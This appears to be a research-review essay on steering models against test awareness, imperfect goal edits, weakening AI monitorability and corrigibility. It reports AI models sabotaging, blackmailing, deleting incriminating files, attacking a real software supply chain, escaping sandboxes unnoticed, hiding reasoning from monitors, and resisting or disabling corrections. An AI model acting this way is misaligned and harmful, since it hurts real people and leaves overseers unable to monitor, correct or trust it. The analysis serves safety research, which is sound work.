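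Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed*, tried this on a model they had trained to write code in a distinctive style when it judged that it was being evaluated. Steering made it write as if it were in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a sign of a test. They computed the steering vector from the model as it was before this training, so the method didn't require knowing what the model had learned to do.

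Anthropic used fourteen vectors on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ten were features related to ideas like fakery, fiction and simulation, and four came from contrasting prompts, such as one describing a test and one describing a normal conversation. In one scenario, the model could delete files that incriminated it while the system was not logging deletions.

| Scenarios | Unedited runs that mention a test | Misaligned runs, unedited | Misaligned runs, most effective vector |
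|---|---|---|---|
| 100 varied temptations | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the 100 temptations, ten random features produced no misaligned actions, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. The 8–9% figure slightly overstates the method's effect because it is the best of fourteen results, and most vectors produced either 1–5% or nothing. If every vector had raised the rate to 4%, the highest of fourteen results would typically have been 7 or 8 out of 100. The random features are also a better control for the ten tested features, which Anthropic scaled to the same size, than for the four prompt vectors, which it did not scale this way.

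The observed misbehaviour rate of 8% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often the model would misbehave if it thought the scenario was real. The true rate could be higher because the edits reduced mentions of a test without always removing them. If an edit removes the model's suspicion in half of all runs, for example, and the model never misbehaves while it is suspicious, an observed rate of 8% implies a rate of 16% among unsuspicious runs. But the edit may also have caused some of the misbehaviour itself. When the steered model deleted the incriminating files, it did not reason about the deletion at all, which is unusual. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have damaged its reasoning, or made it take every available action without considering the ethics.

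The 0% for financial crimes is ambiguous too. The model may refuse to commit such crimes whether or not it suspects a test, or it may still have suspected one after the edit without writing that down.

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that training had also improved it in other ways. Even with the most effective vector applied, it misbehaved less than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in response to about 11% of the same temptations. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly to the edits and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. The edits also removed almost all of that version's mentions of a test, so the final version may have seemed better partly because the edits failed to remove all its suspicion of being tested.

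The later results are weaker. In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, suppressing test awareness modestly increased misbehaviour in simulated conversations, but random vectors had a similar, smaller effect. If a test-awareness vector adds 5 percentage points to the rate of misbehaviour and random vectors add 3, only about 2 points are evidence about test awareness. Some test-awareness vectors also slightly increased blackmail, while random vectors did not. On tests of deception and flattery, some test-awareness vectors improved the model's behaviour, but random vectors sometimes had effects just as large.

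*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that steering against test awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even when steered, it misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. By June 2026, Anthropic had found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, though this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

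These experiments assume that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, but Claude Mythos 5 did the opposite in July 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), it tried to attack real people through their software supply chain. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Removing test awareness could therefore make a model look safer in one test and more dangerous in another. The incident also counts against steering a deployed model towards believing that it is always in a test.

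### Is a lower rate of harm always a gain?

According to the forum post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card*, Anthropic announced in 2026 that, as a safeguard in a released product, it would alter users' requests and steer the model without telling them in a narrow set of cases. After heavy criticism, it changed the plan within 48 hours. Flagged requests now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users can see the switch. This visibility helps when an edit is unreliable, because users can't report a safeguard's misfires if they don't know it exists.

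The argument for using imperfect edits is that fewer people are harmed when a harmful act becomes rarer. If developers wait for a perfect method, the act continues at the higher rate in the meantime.

One objection is that a partial edit gives false assurance. Suppose an agent attempts a harmful act in 10% of runs and human reviewers stop 95% of the attempts, so 0.5% of runs end in harm. An edit cuts the attempts to 1% of runs, which reassures the company enough that it dismisses the reviewers. Now 1% of runs end in harm, twice as many as before. With the reviewers still in place, only 0.05% would have. Defenders of the edit can fairly blame the dismissal for the increase. But review is expensive, so companies will predictably be tempted to cut it, and a developer who deploys a partial edit should decide beforehand which other checks have to stay.

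Another objection concerns failures that nobody can undo. If an agent will run 1,000 times, an edit that cuts the chance of disaster from 10% to 1% per run still leaves a disaster practically certain. The edit only postpones the first one, on average from the 10th run to the 100th. The delay is worth more if people use it to find a better fix. The objection is also much weaker for an agent that will run only a few times. Over five runs, the same edit cuts the chance of a disaster from 41% to 5%.

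Edits can also backfire on particular inputs and harm people who would otherwise have been safe. Most medicines have side effects too, and doctors prescribe them when the benefits are larger. The same reasoning works for edits when the benefits and harms fall on the same people, or when nobody can predict who will be harmed. It works less well if an edit reliably backfires on requests in one language, for example, because speakers of that language are then harmed to make everyone else safer.

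### Deploy, restrict or reject?

Suppose an edit cuts a harmful act from 10% of runs to 1% overall, but makes it more common on 2% of inputs. The overall figure limits how bad the backfiring can be. If all the remaining harm came from those inputs, the rate on them would be 1% / 2%, or 50%. The numbers might look like this for 10,000 runs:

| Inputs | Runs | Harmful acts before | Harmful acts after |
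|---|---|---|---|
| Edit works | 9,800 | 980 | 20 |
| Edit backfires | 200 | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Testers would miss the backfiring if they ran each input once. To detect a rise from 10% to 40% on a single input, they need about 30 runs with the edit and 30 without.

The edit is worth deploying if the unedited model is already in use and would otherwise stay in use, the harm is reversible, and the harmful act does about as much damage on inputs where the edit backfires as on those where it works. The edit prevents 960 harmful acts and causes 60, so it is still worth using if acts on the backfiring inputs do up to 16 times as much damage as the others.

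A goal edit that backfires on some inputs is worth restricting if those inputs are recognisable. If a detector flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and a person handles every flagged request safely, that person has 670 requests to handle and harmful acts fall from 100 to 27. Turning the edit off on flagged inputs would take less human work, but 94 harmful acts would remain, because the 490 false alarms would return to the 10% rate of harmful acts from before the edit. So a detector can be accurate enough for deciding when to call a person but not for deciding when to switch off the edit.

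A goal edit that works only some of the time is not an acceptable basis for deployment if one harmful act would be intolerable and nobody has to run the model. Running the edited model would lead to 100 harmful acts, while not running it would lead to none. The edit is also a bad choice where hostile users can pick the inputs. Once inputs that make the edit backfire exceed about 25% of use, the edited model does more harm than the unedited one, and an attacker who has found one such input can send it repeatedly.

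If people would instead tolerate one harmful act in 10,000 runs, other safeguards would have to stop 99% of the edited model's attempts, compared with 99.9% of the unedited model's. The edit lets those safeguards miss ten times as large a share of attempts, but this helps less if they tend to fail on the same inputs as the edit. Whether existing safeguards can stop even 99% depends mostly on how well people can monitor the model.

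### What monitoring can now bear

Developers often have one AI model monitor another's actions, written reasoning, or both, and block harmful actions. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

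*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models the limit was about 6 minutes. A monitor has less to read when a model can do this much reasoning without writing it down. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

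AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off and ordered it to escape, so these figures don't measure how often a released model would try. But they show that this kind of monitor falls far short of stopping 99% of attempts. If it missed 45% of the edited agent's 100 harmful acts, 45 would still do damage.

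The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. So a developer can give an edited agent more freedom on tasks where harm would require a long plan. If a single short command could destroy a database, withholding permission to run it is safer than relying on the edit or the monitor.

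Time is unlikely to help, since AISI saw no sign that the trend would reverse on its own. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better base models reason better without writing, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. They call their measures of these abilities imperfect, but expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent. A developer who deploys a partial edit because monitoring catches its failures will have to check that this is still true for each new model.

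### What correction requires

An edit can reduce how often a model causes harm without correcting the model. Correction requires at least five things, and a change in the rate of harm establishes none of them.

The developer needs to know what part of the model to edit. Wentworth's proposal to give a network's search process a new goal assumes that researchers can find both the process and the goal, which nobody has yet done in a frontier model.

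They also need **confirmation that the edit worked**, and one successful run is weak evidence. Kortukov and colleagues sampled ten responses to each prompt from four reasoning models. Depending on the model and the behaviour, the ten responses were inconsistent on 23% to 88% of prompts. In one pair of responses to the same request, the model was 70% likely to comply after opening its reasoning with "Okay, so I need to" and 40% likely after "Alright, so I need to". If a developer sees a refusal after an edit, it could easily be due to this kind of variation instead of the edit.

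The edit must leave **no new harmful goal** in control of the agent. Suppose an agent pursues a harmful goal in 60% of runs, a good one in 30% and another harmful one in 10%. If an edit deletes the main harmful goal and the others keep their relative strengths, the good goal rises to 75% of runs and the remaining harmful one to 25%. Someone who tested only for the deleted goal would conclude that the edit had completely succeeded.

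The change also needs **persistence**, and a partial edit can leave the agent chances to remove it. Suppose the edit works in 99% of tasks, but the old goal returns in the other 1%, and in a tenth of those the agent permanently disables the edit. The chance that the edit is gone after 1,000 tasks is then about 63%.

That example fails the last requirement, that the agent **does not work against the change**. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, even though most goals give an agent a reason to resist. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 10 units of its present goal if people leave it alone and 2 if they change its goal. Judged by its present goal, accepting the change would leave it 8 units worse off.

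Soares and colleagues studied this problem for an agent with a shutdown button. One idea is to compensate the agent, in this case by adding 8 units to its score whenever people correct it. The agent then has no reason to prevent the correction, but it also has no reason to protect the button or build it into any new system it creates. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. Developers could try to install corrigibility with an edit, but that would work only if the agent didn't resist the edit, at least until it had taken effect.

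Models' statements about this are weak evidence, and not all of them are reassuring. Anthropic held three long interviews with Claude Mythos Preview about what it would not consent to. In at least two, its answers included an objection to changes to its values or behaviour that Anthropic did not disclose to the people using it, which disclosure would resolve. Its answers were positive about safety testing and its eventual replacement. In a separate set of interviews, its answers included a warning in 83% of cases that its reports about itself might be unreliable because they came from training.

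An agent that noticed an edit could resist it more effectively. Lindsey (2025) inserted the activations for a concept into Claude models and asked whether they detected an injected thought. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, noticed and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable settings. Llama-3.3-70B's recoveries from off-topic steering are less clear evidence that a model notices edits, since off-topic text alone can trigger them. McKenzie and colleagues found recoveries about as common with vectors made from Wikipedia text (3.6%) as with features, so the effect doesn't depend on one way of making the vector.

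McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot tell harmful steering from helpful steering, so its tendency to recover from steering could protect it from an attacker but also undo a developer's correction. Training a smaller model on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more successful. Prompting did help Llama recover more often, so a system prompt that tells an agent to check its own work might weaken a steering vector the same developer relies on. Developers should therefore test the two together.

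An edit could also become less useful in testing if the model notices it. A model that can tell its activations have been altered may conclude that it is being tested, which is the belief that steering against test awareness is supposed to remove.
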